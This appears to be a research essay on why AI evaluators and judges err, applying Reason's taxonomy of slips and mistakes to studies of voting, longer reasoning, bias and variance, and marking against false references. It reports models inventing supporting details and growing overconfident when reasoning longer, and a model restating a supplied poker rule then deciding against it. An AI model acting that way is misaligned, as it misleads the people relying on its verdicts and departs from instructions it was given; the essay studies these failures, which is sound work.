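If an AI evaluator's errors have different causes, longer deliberation should correct some and leave others unchanged. Five predictions can be inferred from Reason's types and from the distinction between facts the evaluator lacks and facts it fails to recall. The experiments that bear on these predictions did not use the taxonomy, and most asked models to answer questions, not to grade answers. Those question-answering experiments can show that a mechanism exists in language models, but not how much it affects an evaluator's verdicts.

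### Slips and rule-based mistakes

Slips should vary between runs, and rechecking or voting should make them rarer. An evaluator that slips has a sound plan, so most of its runs should end in the right verdict. A recheck can also catch a slip, because the mark disagrees with the reasoning above it. The prediction would be wrong if slips recurred on the same scripts in run after run, or if voting reduced them no more than it reduced other errors. To test this, a developer has to identify slips by the mismatch between reasoning and mark, because defining them as errors that vary between runs would make the prediction true by definition.

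Rule-based mistakes should recur across runs, because the feature that triggers the rule is present every time. More thinking should correct them only when it brings up a countersign. For example, an evaluator might give the remainder proof no marks because examples prove nothing. Writing that the student has listed every possible remainder would give it a reason to drop the rule, but writing another page on why examples prove nothing would not. The prediction would be wrong if voting across runs removed most of these mistakes, or if longer reasoning corrected them just as often without mentioning the countersign.

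### Errors in reasoning from adequate facts

When an evaluator has all the facts but reasons badly from them, as the teacher did with the dot drawing, longer reasoning should help up to a limit. The evaluator can use the extra steps to try a small case or compare explanations, but each step can also go wrong. If each step had a 1 per cent chance of an uncorrected error, the chance of at least one would be 18 per cent after 20 steps and 63 per cent after 100. The prediction would be wrong if longer reasoning made no difference when the prompt contained every necessary fact, or if accuracy kept rising no matter how long the evaluator reasoned.

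*Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) found such a limit in three small reasoning models, which write out a long analysis before they answer. Whenever a model was about to end its analysis, the researchers suppressed the end marker and added the word "Wait". On grade-school mathematics problems, one model's accuracy rose from 82.2 to 87.3 per cent as its average analysis grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens (words or pieces of words), then fell to 70.3 per cent at about 16,000 tokens. All three models showed a similar rise and fall, including on harder problems. However, 16,000 tokens is far more analysis than a grade-school problem needs, and accuracy may not decline when a model reasons at length without being forced to.

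### Missing facts

Thinking should not supply a fact that the evaluator has never stored and the prompt doesn't contain. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, prove a version of this. They consider questions whose answers don't follow from any general pattern, such as a particular person's birthday, and any procedure that only queries a fixed model, which includes both longer reasoning and voting. Let A be the correct answer, M the trained model, T everything the model writes and R the final response. For a given question,

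I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; M)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. What the model writes depends on A only through what the model learned in training, so no amount of writing can reveal more about A than M already contains. If training revealed nothing about A, the response is a guess.

An evaluator choosing between "correct" and "incorrect" should therefore perform at chance if the verdict depends entirely on the missing fact and both verdicts are equally likely. Often one verdict is more likely. For example, a student may state an unfamiliar theorem that other known facts make plausible or absurd, in which case thinking could help. The prediction would be wrong if longer thinking raised accuracy well above chance when nothing in the model or the prompt was relevant to the missing fact.

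Thinking for longer may instead lead a model to invent support and become more confident. Zhao and colleagues gave 14 models factual questions without a search tool and allowed them to answer "I don't know". On one set of short questions, GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers rose by over 15 percentage points as its average analysis grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, had previously declined 95 per cent of the questions it newly got wrong on that set. In one case its analysis moved from "maybe in 2005" to near certainty, using details it had made up. But two of the 14 models gave fewer wrong answers when they thought for longer, mostly because they declined more questions. An evaluator that must return a verdict can't decline, so any added confidence would have to appear in how certain it says it is or how it justifies the wrong mark.

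### Stored but unrecalled facts

Longer thinking should recover some facts that the evaluator has stored but fails to retrieve at first. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the Wikipedia text that preceded it, and as known if the model could answer four differently phrased questions about it. The strongest models had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33 per cent without thinking. Thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that models had stored but did not know without it.

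*Thinking to Recall* (2026) identifies two reasons for such gains. Writing more gives a model more computation, whatever it writes, and writing down related facts can help it recall the one it needs. The second process is risky because inventing a related fact makes a wrong final answer more likely. An evaluator that recalls a forgotten theorem this way can therefore also invent support for a wrong mark.

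An evaluator may need this help less often than a model answering questions, since the student's work often names the theorem. Calderon and colleagues found that models struggled to answer questions that reversed the order in which a text presents a fact, but not to recognise the answer among several options. The prediction would be wrong if thinking helped models produce facts they had stored no more often than facts they had never stored.

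### An invented example of voting

In this invented example, an evaluator marks 1,000 answers as correct or incorrect. On 800 of them it has a sound plan but a 10 per cent chance of a slip. On another 100 it applies a wrong rule that errs 90 per cent of the time. On the last 100 it lacks a necessary fact and guesses, with a 50 per cent chance of being right. The developer can take one verdict on each answer or the majority of five.

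If a single verdict is wrong with probability p and the runs are independent, the majority is wrong when three, four or five verdicts are wrong:

P(majority wrong) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

This is the binomial formula for five votes. The 10 is the number of ways to choose which three verdicts are wrong, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose which four are. For an odd number of votes n, the general formula is the sum of C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every k above n/2, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k votes from n. With p = 0.1 and five votes, the result is about 0.0086, or about 7 errors in 800 answers.

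| Cause of error | Answers | Expected errors, one verdict | Majority of five | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 800 | 80 | 7 | 0 |
| Wrong rule | 100 | 90 | 99 | 100 |
| Missing fact | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| All | 1,000 | 220 | 156 | 150 |

Voting moves each answer towards the verdict that the evaluator gives most often. This removes nearly all the slips, but also most of the lucky exceptions to the wrong rule. The last column uses a result from *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026). With unlimited votes, accuracy approaches the share of items that a single call gets right more than half the time, plus half the share that it gets right exactly half the time. Five votes achieve most of the possible gain here. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) similarly reports that real AI judges' verdicts stabilise quickly over the first few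 votes, then more slowly.

Agreement between votes is only a rough guide to correctness. All five verdicts would agree on about 538 of the 1,000 answers, but they would be wrong on about 62 of those, 59 of them because of the wrong rule.

Real models show a similar pattern. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) had each of two small models answer 198 graduate-level science questions at least 64 times each. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6 per cent of the questions for one model and 65.7 per cent for the other. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2 to 36.9 per cent for the first model and from 27.3 to 31.3 per cent for the second, because it rose a great deal on a few questions. Since the models got most questions wrong, some of the losses may have occurred because a model lacked the relevant knowledge and favoured a wrong option. Voting makes a guess of that kind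 less accurate, so the coin toss in the invented example is a mild case.

### When runs are not independent

The formula holds only if an error in one run doesn't make an error more likely in another run on the same answer. This condition can fail if, for example, a later run can see an earlier verdict. If all five runs always returned the same verdict on an answer, all 220 errors would remain after voting.

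The example also assumes that all 800 answers carry the same risk of a slip. Suppose instead that the layout of 40 answers causes a slip on every run, and the other 40 expected slips are spread evenly across the remaining 760. One verdict per answer still produces 80 slips, but a majority of five verdicts leaves 41 instead of 7.

A developer who knows the correct verdicts can sometimes tell from two verdicts per answer that voting will help. Liu proves that three votes must beat one if answers with exactly one right verdict are more than twice as common as answers with two wrong ones. The original example narrowly fails this test, with 21.2 and 11.4 per cent, although three votes would reduce its errors from 220 to about 170. Passing the test guarantees a gain for every mix of causes consistent with those two percentages, but an evaluator that fails it may still benefit from voting.

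Taking votes from different models doesn't guarantee independence either. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. The ten together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate judges they tested, including judges from different companies.

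### Voting, a second check and a longer chain

Methods like voting are called parallel scaling and longer chains are called sequential scaling. *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (2026) describes the two as complementary. Runs in a vote don't share their output, so a slip in one can't affect the others, but neither can a countersign that one of them detects. If only one run in five finds the flaw in a rule, the vote discards its verdict.

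A longer chain of reasoning can use a countersign or a recalled fact as soon as it appears, but its early errors also persist. Zhao and colleagues found that, on one set of questions, a model's wrong final answers first appeared 45.7 per cent of the way through its reasoning at low effort and 17.2 per cent at high effort. High effort produced over eight times as much text, so the wrong answer probably did not appear after fewer words. But much more reasoning followed it, often repeating the wrong answer with invented details.

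A second check falls between these two. It can catch a mark that contradicts the first run's reasoning, but if the checker is the same model, it probably has the same wrong rule, and the first verdict may make that rule look stronger. A different model might have other rules, much as a colleague with a fresh view can catch a person's error of diagnosis, but the correlations that Hossain and colleagues found suggest that switching models often won't be enough.

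Ghosal and colleagues compared a longer chain of thought with voting at the same total number of tokens. With 16,000 tokens, voting was up to 22 per cent more accurate. They lengthened the chains by forcing the model to keep reasoning, so the comparison may overstate the advantage of voting.

### Bias and variance

Statisticians divide errors in a similar way, into bias, which is systematic, and variance, which is inconsistent. Domingos, in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition and its Applications*, gives a version for answers that are simply right or wrong. For an AI evaluator, the main verdict is the one it gives most often. Bias is 0 if the main verdict is right and 1 if it is wrong, and variance is the chance that a single run departs from it. With two possible verdicts,

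error = variance, if the main verdict is right

error = 1 − variance, if the main verdict is wrong

In the invented example, the variance is 0.1 for both the slips and the wrong rule. Variance causes all the error in the slips group. It reduces the error in the wrong-rule group from 1 to 0.9, because any departure from a wrong verdict is right. Voting removes variance, so it lowers the error for slips and raises it for the wrong rule.

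Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured this split as reasoning lengthened in *The Hot Mess of AI*, to learn whether capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. They ran several models, usually at least 30 times per task, on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. When they compared runs on the same question, variance also made up a larger share of the error in longer runs than in shorter ones, although accuracy was similar.

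Larger reasoning budgets, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced the share of variance in all but one model. The two findings are compatible because an early difficulty may make a run longer, whereas a developer sets the budget in advance. Studies that compare doctors' accuracy with the time they take have the same weakness, since difficult cases may also take longer. In a separate test, averaging several of one model's answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged.

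Critics dispute what the growing share of variance means. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that a long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the answer options than a short one, which would be a property of the question and not of the model. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that a share doesn't measure the size of the error. If longer thinking corrected most of the wrong-rule errors in the invented example but didn't change the slips, the evaluator would be better, yet variance would make up a larger share of its errors. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that a model's error can fall while this share rises.

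Variance corresponds only loosely to slips, and bias to mistakes. A slip counts as bias if the layout of a prompt triggers it every time. A knowledge-based mistake can count as variance, because an evaluator that reasons badly about an unfamiliar proof may go wrong differently in each run. A missing fact produces variance if the evaluator guesses afresh each time, and bias if it always makes the same wrong guess. The distinction between variance and bias shows whether voting can help, but not why the error occurred.

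Variance may also make longer thinking look more useful than it is. Ghosal and colleagues explain the rise and fall in accuracy with a simple model in which answers spread around a centre. If the centre is far from the right answer, more spread makes the right answer more likely at first, then less likely as the answers scatter too widely. If the centre is already right, more spread only lowers accuracy. In one AI model they tested, the spread increased with thinking. In the taxonomy's terms, a longer chain could therefore correct some rule-based mistakes just by making verdicts more erratic, while causing new errors elsewhere. A developer who sees such corrections should check whether the reasoning mentions a countersign.

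### Two rival predictions

A rival view is that more thinking reduces every type of error. Ghosal and colleagues describe a similar belief as prevailing among researchers. The taxonomy also predicts fewer slips and fewer errors from unrecalled facts, but it doesn't predict fewer errors from wrong rules that no countersign interrupts or from facts the model never stored. Average accuracy can't settle the matter, because it can rise even when one type of error increases. In the invented example, total errors fall by 64 while errors from the wrong rule rise by 9.

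The evidence is mixed on whether extra thinking mainly harms easy judgements, as it might if an evaluator that is already right can only change to a wrong answer. For voting, *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) found the reverse, with more votes helping on easy questions and hurting on difficult ones. Results for longer chains of thought fit the idea better, since forced thinking eventually reduced accuracy even on grade-school problems. But such harm need not be caused by the problems being easy. If longer thinking reversed 50 of 1,000 verdicts at random, it would add about 45 errors if 95 per cent of the verdicts had been right, and none on average if half had been right.

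A developer could test the three views against each other using sets of answers on which the evaluator starts with the same error rate, but for different reasons. One set might contain valid proofs that look like lists of examples, another might depend on facts too recent for the model to have stored, and a third might require long but routine arithmetic. The two rival views predict that longer thinking will affect all three sets about equally, because they are equally difficult for the evaluator. The taxonomy predicts that longer thinking will help with the arithmetic up to a limit, help with the proofs only when the reasoning brings up the countersign, and barely change accuracy on the recent facts.

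## Do AI evaluators make slips, and does thinking remove them?

Researchers have mostly studied the two signs of a slip in an AI evaluator separately. Some rerun a judge on identical input and count how often its verdict changes, while others check whether its verdicts follow from its rationales. There is little data on slips inside a judge's reasoning, so the evidence comes from models that play poker, take psychological tests or predict what a program will print.

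### Different verdicts on identical input

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) had four judges compare answers from ten models with a fixed reference answer, repeating each comparison ten times. The temperature was zero, so the verdicts should hardly have varied. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts, two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave different verdicts on an average of 4.9 per cent of comparisons, compared with 5.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and only 0.13 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Ayyagari suspects that tiny rounding differences in the cloud service change some verdicts, but did not test this.

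Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on most comparisons and was close to evenly split on a few, so its changes of verdict do not look like slips scattered at random. If every comparison carried the same risk, a slip rate of about 2.5 per cent per run would produce the observed disagreement. About 23 per cent of comparisons would then change at least once over ten runs, and in 89 per cent of those a single run would differ from the other nine. In fact, only 12.5 per cent of comparisons changed, and a single run differed from the rest in just 26 per cent of those. Half of the comparisons that changed split 7 to 3 or more evenly.

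An undecided evaluator has no settled verdict to slip from. The two answers may be equally good, so that neither verdict is an error, or the evaluator may be making a mistake on some runs and avoiding it on others. A single run that disagrees with all the others is more likely to be a slip, and such runs made up about 1 in 300 of Gemini's verdicts. This figure is rough because an undecided evaluator will sometimes split 9 to 1 by chance, and a slip on an undecided comparison is hard to detect.

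Other studies suggest that verdicts change mainly on close calls. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns the probability that an answer meets a rubric criterion. Over five passes, its verdict changed only where that probability averaged within 0.1 of 0.5. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), 21.2 per cent of outcomes on Arena-Hard prompts changed when the researchers reran the judge unchanged. They had chosen two almost evenly matched models, so many comparisons were probably close.

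The rate of disagreement is therefore weak evidence about slips unless we also know how the disagreements are spread across items. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports 86 per cent consistency within a judge at a temperature of 1.0, which could come from a few slips on every item or from nearly random verdicts on some items. Repeated runs can distinguish these patterns but can't show which verdict is right, and Ayyagari had no correct verdicts to compare them with.

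### Verdicts that contradict their rationale

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) looked for verdicts that contradicted their explanations. Five models read a requirement and a short Python function, said whether the function met the requirement, and then explained their answer. GPT-4o labelled whether each explanation supported its verdict, without judging the code. It found 61 contradictions in its own output, 98 in Llama 3.1's, 147 in Gemini 2.0 Flash's and 158 in Mistral Small 3.1's. The published counts and error rates imply nearly 2,900 explanations per model, so about 2 to 5 per cent contradicted their verdicts.

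Most of these contradictions are probably not slips. The models gave their verdicts first, so the verdicts could not have departed from a plan set out in the explanations. A model may instead have answered too quickly and produced a better analysis while explaining. Each model's contradictions also went mostly in one direction. In 93 per cent of GPT-4o's, the verdict rejected code that the explanation approved. Random slips would mostly have done the opposite, turning intended rejections into approvals, because GPT-4o rejected most of the programs. In 88 per cent of Gemini's, the verdict accepted code that the explanation faulted.

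Some contradictions may also come from the labelling. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for testing judges, used an automatic classifier to infer a verdict from each rationale. The inferred verdict matched the judge's own 86.9 per cent of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.9 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Human annotators found much less inconsistency than the classifier did. When the judge's verdict was wrong, the classifier inferred the correct verdict from 14 per cent of rationales, but people did so from only 2 per cent. People inferred the judge's own wrong verdict from 87 per cent and mostly couldn't tell which verdict the rest supported.

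Most wrong verdicts agreed with the reasoning given for them. A second check that only compared each verdict with its rationale would have corrected about one wrong verdict in fifty. Slips may have caused more of the errors than that, because a slip early in the reasoning can lead to a wrong rationale and a wrong verdict that agree with each other.

### Slips inside the reasoning

Finding slips of this kind requires checking the reasoning step by step. Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, did this for four reasoning models that predicted the output of 427 Python programs. Each program came with five ordinary inputs, five edge cases such as empty strings, and two invalid inputs. The researchers ran the programs to get the correct outputs, then read the reasoning behind every wrong prediction. An evaluator does similar work when it grades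 a program without running it, although the models in this study weren't grading anything.

The models' accuracy ranged from 85 to 98 per cent, depending on the model and the type of input. Abdollahi and colleagues sorted about 1,400 errors on valid inputs into nine types, and three of these resemble slips or lapses:

| Type of error | Number | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoned correctly but reported the wrong result | 116 | 8% |
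| Misread the input | 97 | 7% |
| Skipped a statement in the program | 113 | 8% |

In one clear slip, Gemini 2.5 Flash worked out the correct string, "aaayyyaba", but wrote "aaayyyaab" as its answer. Slips like this were rare. Each of the three types affected fewer than 1 in 100 of the models' approximately 17,000 predictions on valid inputs.

Nearly half of the 1,400 errors were miscalculations, which are harder to classify. When Gemini added 2, 3, 1 and 2 and got 9, it probably slipped, since a model that can follow a program can usually add small numbers. Other miscalculations involved converting huge numbers to binary or combining them bit by bit. A model may have no reliable method for these, which would make the error more like a knowledge-based mistake. Each model predicted each output only once, so the study can't show which errors would have recurred.

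### Stating a rule and deciding against it

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) studied language models playing Texas Hold'em poker. Wang gave them a betting rule based on two numbers. Equity is the share of the pot that a hand can expect to win, and pot odds are the amount a player must add to stay in, divided by the size of the pot once that amount is added. The player should fold if equity is lower than pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 higher, and otherwise call, which means matching the current bet. Before each move, the model wrote down its estimates of both numbers, restated the rule and announced a decision.

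The models almost always did what they had announced. Claude Haiku 4.5's action contradicted its announcement in 0.7 per cent of cases, and DeepSeek-Reasoner's did in 1.4 per cent. A program that inferred Haiku's decision from free text had given a mismatch rate of 26 per cent, largely because a sentence such as "I could call here, but raising is stronger" mentions two moves. As in *PRIMEAPE*, a crude measurement made the model look much less consistent than it was.

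The announced decisions were less reliable. Wang traced the causes of 653 of Haiku's errors. In 218 of them (33 per cent), Haiku made reasonable estimates and restated the rule correctly, but decided against it. For example, it estimated an equity of 0.42 and pot odds of 0.167, so under the rule it should have raised, but it called because of the hand's "marginal strength". Another 38 per cent of the errors came from bad estimates, and the remaining 29 per cent were close to a threshold.

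These 218 decisions seem to be rule-based mistakes rather than slips. As in a slip, Haiku had the right rule and adequate facts but departed from them. However, 99.5 per cent of the departures were too cautious, and a failure of execution should not be so one-sided. Haiku seems to have followed a competing rule against raising on weak-looking hands. The decisions also resemble violations, because Haiku restated its instructions and then gave a reason for not following them. An evaluator would do the same if it restated that a complete proof gets four marks and then gave three because the proof was clumsy.

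### Losing a rule after finding it

In the poker study, Wang supplied the rule. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested whether models could find a rule themselves and keep to it, using a card-sorting test that psychologists give to people. The model matches each card to one of four others by colour, shape or number. It learns only whether each match was right, and after five correct matches in a row the rule changes without warning.

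Haznitrama and colleagues found that when the weaker models saw the cards as images, they made most of their errors after finding the right rule. A model would either drift away from the rule or return to one that the feedback had rejected. Drifting is the better candidate for a slip, because the researchers counted it only after three correct matches in a row, when the model had good evidence for its rule. A model can also return to a rejected rule while it is still searching, so that error doesn't show that it had the right rule at the time.

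Some of the drift may come from misreading the cards. A model that mistakes three shapes for four will choose the wrong card even if it is following the right rule, and models generally did worse with images than with text. On the harder image version, notes that restated the model's current guess and the earlier feedback at every turn seemed to raise scores, though the effect was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052). If the effect is real, it suggests that some models were losing track of the rule and that reminders can prevent this.

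### Evaluations with many steps

Rare slips matter more in a long evaluation, because small risks add up over many steps. An evaluator that slipped as often as Haiku acted against its announced decisions would have about an even chance of slipping at least once in 99 steps. On a rubric with 99 separate items, a slip may affect only one mark. But in a proof, misreading a definition on the third line can make every later line that uses it look wrong. Gemini's addition error spread this way because the program used the result to calculate later terms.

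This calculation assumes that slips are independent and equally likely at every step, but they may become more likely as the task gets longer. In another of Haznitrama and colleagues' tests, the model looks for hidden tokens by opening one box at a time. It has the rules and its full move history, so it needs no outside knowledge. The easier version has 8 boxes and allows 64 guesses, while the harder one has 12 and allows 144. The score is the share of tokens found, reduced in proportion to avoidable errors, such as reopening a box the model already knows is empty. With images, Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.00 on the easier version and 0.79 on the harder one.

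People made different errors from the models, mainly because they forgot their moves. They averaged 0.90 when they had to remember their moves and 0.98 when they could see the history. Several models scored near zero on the harder images even when they could see the history. Adding a text description raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99, although the text contained no new information. An evaluator that reads only text may therefore slip less often on long tasks than these results suggest. The harder version also adds a second token to track, so its length may not explain the lower scores.

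In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) tested whether models can keep track of changing values. Each model read a list that repeatedly assigned new values to 46 categories, such as a new style for "visual art", and then had to give the first or latest value for each. With 3 values per category, the 39 models averaged about 94 per cent on both questions. With 300 per category, accuracy fell to 25 per cent for first values and 3 per cent for latest ones. In 56 per cent of errors on latest values, the model gave an earlier value from the right category. An evaluator that follows a variable through a long program could make the same error, though it would usually have to track far fewer assignments than the 13,800 in a list with 300 values per category.

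The six reasoning models did better than the other 33 on only one of the two questions. They averaged 178 on recalling first values, compared with 150 for the others, on a scale that runs to about 188. They had no advantage on latest values, and OpenAI's o1 ranked first of the 39 models on first values but 35th on latest values. The reasoning models differ from the rest in size and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of thinking. The test also doesn't show how errors build on each other, because the models answered only after reading the whole list.

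### Does rechecking remove slips?

The taxonomy predicts that voting or a second look will make slips rarer. In Ayyagari's experiment, voting would overrule nearly all of Gemini's lone dissenting runs, where the split was 9 to 1. These are the verdicts that look like slips, so the prediction holds for them, but only as a matter of arithmetic. Most of the comparisons on which Gemini's verdicts varied were split more evenly, and with a 70–30 split, a majority of five runs would still return the less common verdict 16 per cent of the time.

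The effect of longer reasoning is less clear. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), judges became less consistent on most measures when they had to give a verdict without first explaining it. One measure was whether the answer with the higher score also won a direct comparison. Some written reasoning seems to make judges more consistent, as the prediction suggests, but a judge's scores may also conflict with its direct comparisons because it applies a different standard in each.

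Asking for more text after the verdict had mixed effects. When *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* also asked the models to correct any code they rejected, the number of contradictory or unclear explanations rose from 24 to 39 for GPT-4o and fell from 185 to 128 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. However, writing a correction isn't the same as rechecking the verdict, and the paper didn't ask the models to change their answers.

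In the poker study, Wang gave Haiku a stricter instruction to apply the rule mechanically and add no qualifications, and the share of decisions that went against the rule fell from 13.9 to 6.8 per cent. If these errors had been slips, forbidding qualifications should have made little difference, so Haiku's extra reflections seem to have caused some of them. Yet DeepSeek-Reasoner, which is trained to reason at length, went against the rule in only 3.1 per cent of decisions, compared with 11.3 per cent for Haiku in the original test. Longer reasoning therefore doesn't always lead a model to depart from a rule, but the two models differ in too many ways to show whether it helps.

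Abdollahi and colleagues came closest to testing a recheck. They took 439 miscalculations, gave the model the correct part of its reasoning and the right result for the failed step, and asked it to continue. The number of errors fell to 181. Some models failed to use the result they were given, and others made a new error later on. The test didn't measure the effect of added deliberation, because it gave the models the right result instead of having them repeat the calculation. A plain recheck might have corrected many of the same errors, especially simple ones like the faulty addition.

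## When do AI evaluators apply the wrong rule?

A wrong rule is hard to notice when it usually gives the right verdict. A judge told to mark factual answers against a supplied reference might instead accept whatever it believes to be true. References are nearly always true, so the two rules give the same verdict on almost every answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) distinguished the two rules by replacing the references with false ones.

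### Marking against a false reference

One question in the experiment asks for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The original reference is Shere Khan, and the replacement is the actor Bing Russell. A language model wrote a full answer in support of each name, which gives four pairings:

| Reference | Answer to mark | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Correct |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Incorrect |
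| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Correct |

The instructions define a correct answer as one that contains the information in the reference and doesn't contradict it, so whether the answer is true doesn't matter. Lee and colleagues subtracted each judge's average accuracy on the last two pairings from its average on the first two. This gap would be 0 percentage points for a judge that only compared answers with references. If a judge ignored the references and graded answers only by whether they were true, without error, it would get the first two pairings right and the last two wrong, and the gap would be 100.

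The 13 judges tested were three GPT models, three Llama models and seven Qwen models, two of which are reasoning ("thinking") versions. The questions came from four datasets, including NQ-Open, which contains questions people typed into Google, and SciQ, which covers school science. In a random swap, the replacement was an answer of the same type taken from a different question, such as one person for another. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 supplied a wrong answer that someone might reasonably give.

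On NQ-Open with random swaps, Qwen-3-30B's accuracy fell from 98.5 per cent with the original references to 69.7 per cent with the false ones. Its thinking version fell from 98.7 to 91.5 per cent, and GPT-5 from 98.4 to 95.7 per cent. Plausible swaps reduced accuracy less, by only 5.8 points for Qwen-3-30B. Larger models were not reliably better. On random swaps, for example, accuracy fell by 30.4 points for Qwen-2.5-32B, compared with 23.7 for the smaller Qwen-2.5-7B.

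### Which rule did the judges follow?

Lee and colleagues conclude that the judges relied too much on their parametric knowledge, meaning what a model has stored in its weights rather than what is in the prompt. The separate pairings suggest that the judges relied on it in different ways. The table shows how often several judges gave the right verdict when a random swap made the reference false.

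| Judge | NQ-Open: accepted the matching answer | NQ-Open: rejected the true answer | SciQ: accepted the matching answer | SciQ: rejected the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.8% | 91.7% | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 74.9% | 64.6% | 47.1% | 23.1% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 54.1% | 94.9% | 18.3% | 91.2% |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking | 96.2% | 70.7% | 92.7% | 24.0% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 50.6% | 88.7% | 14.7% | 83.9% |
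| Qwen-3-30B, thinking | 98.2% | 83.6% | 94.4% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5 | 98.7% | 92.6% | 98.8% | 91.8% |

A judge that marked answers by truth alone would score close to zero in every column. Qwen-2.5-72B came closest to this on SciQ, where it was wrong more often than not both on answers that matched the false reference and on those that didn't. Qwen-3-30B rejected about 85 per cent of both kinds on SciQ, as if an answer had to agree with the reference and also be true.

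The thinking version of Qwen-3-4B was wrong about almost the opposite set of answers from the ordinary version, although their average accuracy with false references was similar (58 and 55 per cent). On SciQ, the thinking version accepted 93 per cent of the answers that matched the reference, but it also failed to reject 76 per cent of the true answers that contradicted it, as if an answer needed only to match the reference or be true.

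These patterns fit the behavioural test for a rule-based mistake, because a feature of the case predicts the wrong verdict. This classification is an interpretation of the results, since Lee and colleagues do not use Reason's types. On this interpretation, the judges applied a good rule, "accept what is true", where it did not fit.

In Reason's account, a rule gets stronger each time it succeeds, and some of the results are consistent with this. The gap was smaller for facts that change quickly, such as who holds a record, than for facts that never change, where a judge's knowledge has always been right. It was also larger when the false reference named someone whose Wikipedia page is among the most viewed than when it named someone obscure. A judge was presumably trained on enough text about Dwayne Johnson to rule out that he played the Elephant Man, but perhaps on too little about an obscure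 person to rule out a similar claim.

Lee and colleagues also tested questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the original reference, replacing the reference with the judge's answer. This nearly eliminated the gap. They infer that the judges can follow the marking procedure when the reference doesn't contradict the judges' own answers.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a small gap means only that the two accuracies are similar. On these questions the *original* reference contradicted the judge's own answer, so if any conflict with a belief causes errors, accuracy should have been lower with the original reference than with the replacement. Perhaps the judge had little confidence in its wrong answers, or could identify the right answer when shown it. In either case, the strength of the belief would matter, not just whether the reference conflicts with it.

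It is also debatable whether a judge should accept an absurd reference. A teacher whose answer key named Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy would rightly suspect a misprint. Lee and colleagues reply that the judge's job is to follow the instructions regardless of what it learned in training. That is a good argument when a fact has changed since the judge was trained. But plausible swaps resemble that situation more than random ones do, and most judges handled them much better. The random swaps show which rule a judge falls back on, but they probably overstate how often that rule would spoil a real evaluation.

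### Why did thinking help one judge and not another?

Lee and colleagues tried several changes to GPT-4o's instructions. One was an explicit instruction to ignore its own knowledge. Another added examples of marking against false references. A third asked for chain-of-thought reasoning of up to five bullet points before the verdict, and a fourth took a majority vote over several such chains. The table gives the accuracy gap in percentage points for each dataset and type of swap.

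| Dataset and swap | Standard instructions | Ignore your own knowledge | Examples | Chain of thought | Chain of thought with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open, random | 37.3 | 22.5 | 33.3 | 40.3 | 42.7 |
| SciQ, random | 48.7 | 34.1 | 49.2 | 66.2 | 65.4 |
| PopQA, random | 27.1 | 18.5 | 25.9 | 15.7 | 16.7 |
| FreshQA, random | 32.8 | 21.5 | 28.4 | 35.0 | 39.6 |
| NQ-Open, plausible | 13.0 | 11.2 | 15.6 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
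| SciQ, plausible | 22.0 | 20.2 | 26.6 | 17.8 | 11.8 |
| PopQA, plausible | 10.9 | 10.4 | 12.4 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| FreshQA, plausible | 8.4 | 7.4 | 9.2 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

Reasoning narrowed the gap for plausible swaps on all four datasets. For random swaps, it widened the gap on three datasets and narrowed it on PopQA, where most questions are about who someone is. Voting over several reasoning chains made little further difference to the gap for random swaps, as expected under the taxonomy when most runs apply the same wrong rule.

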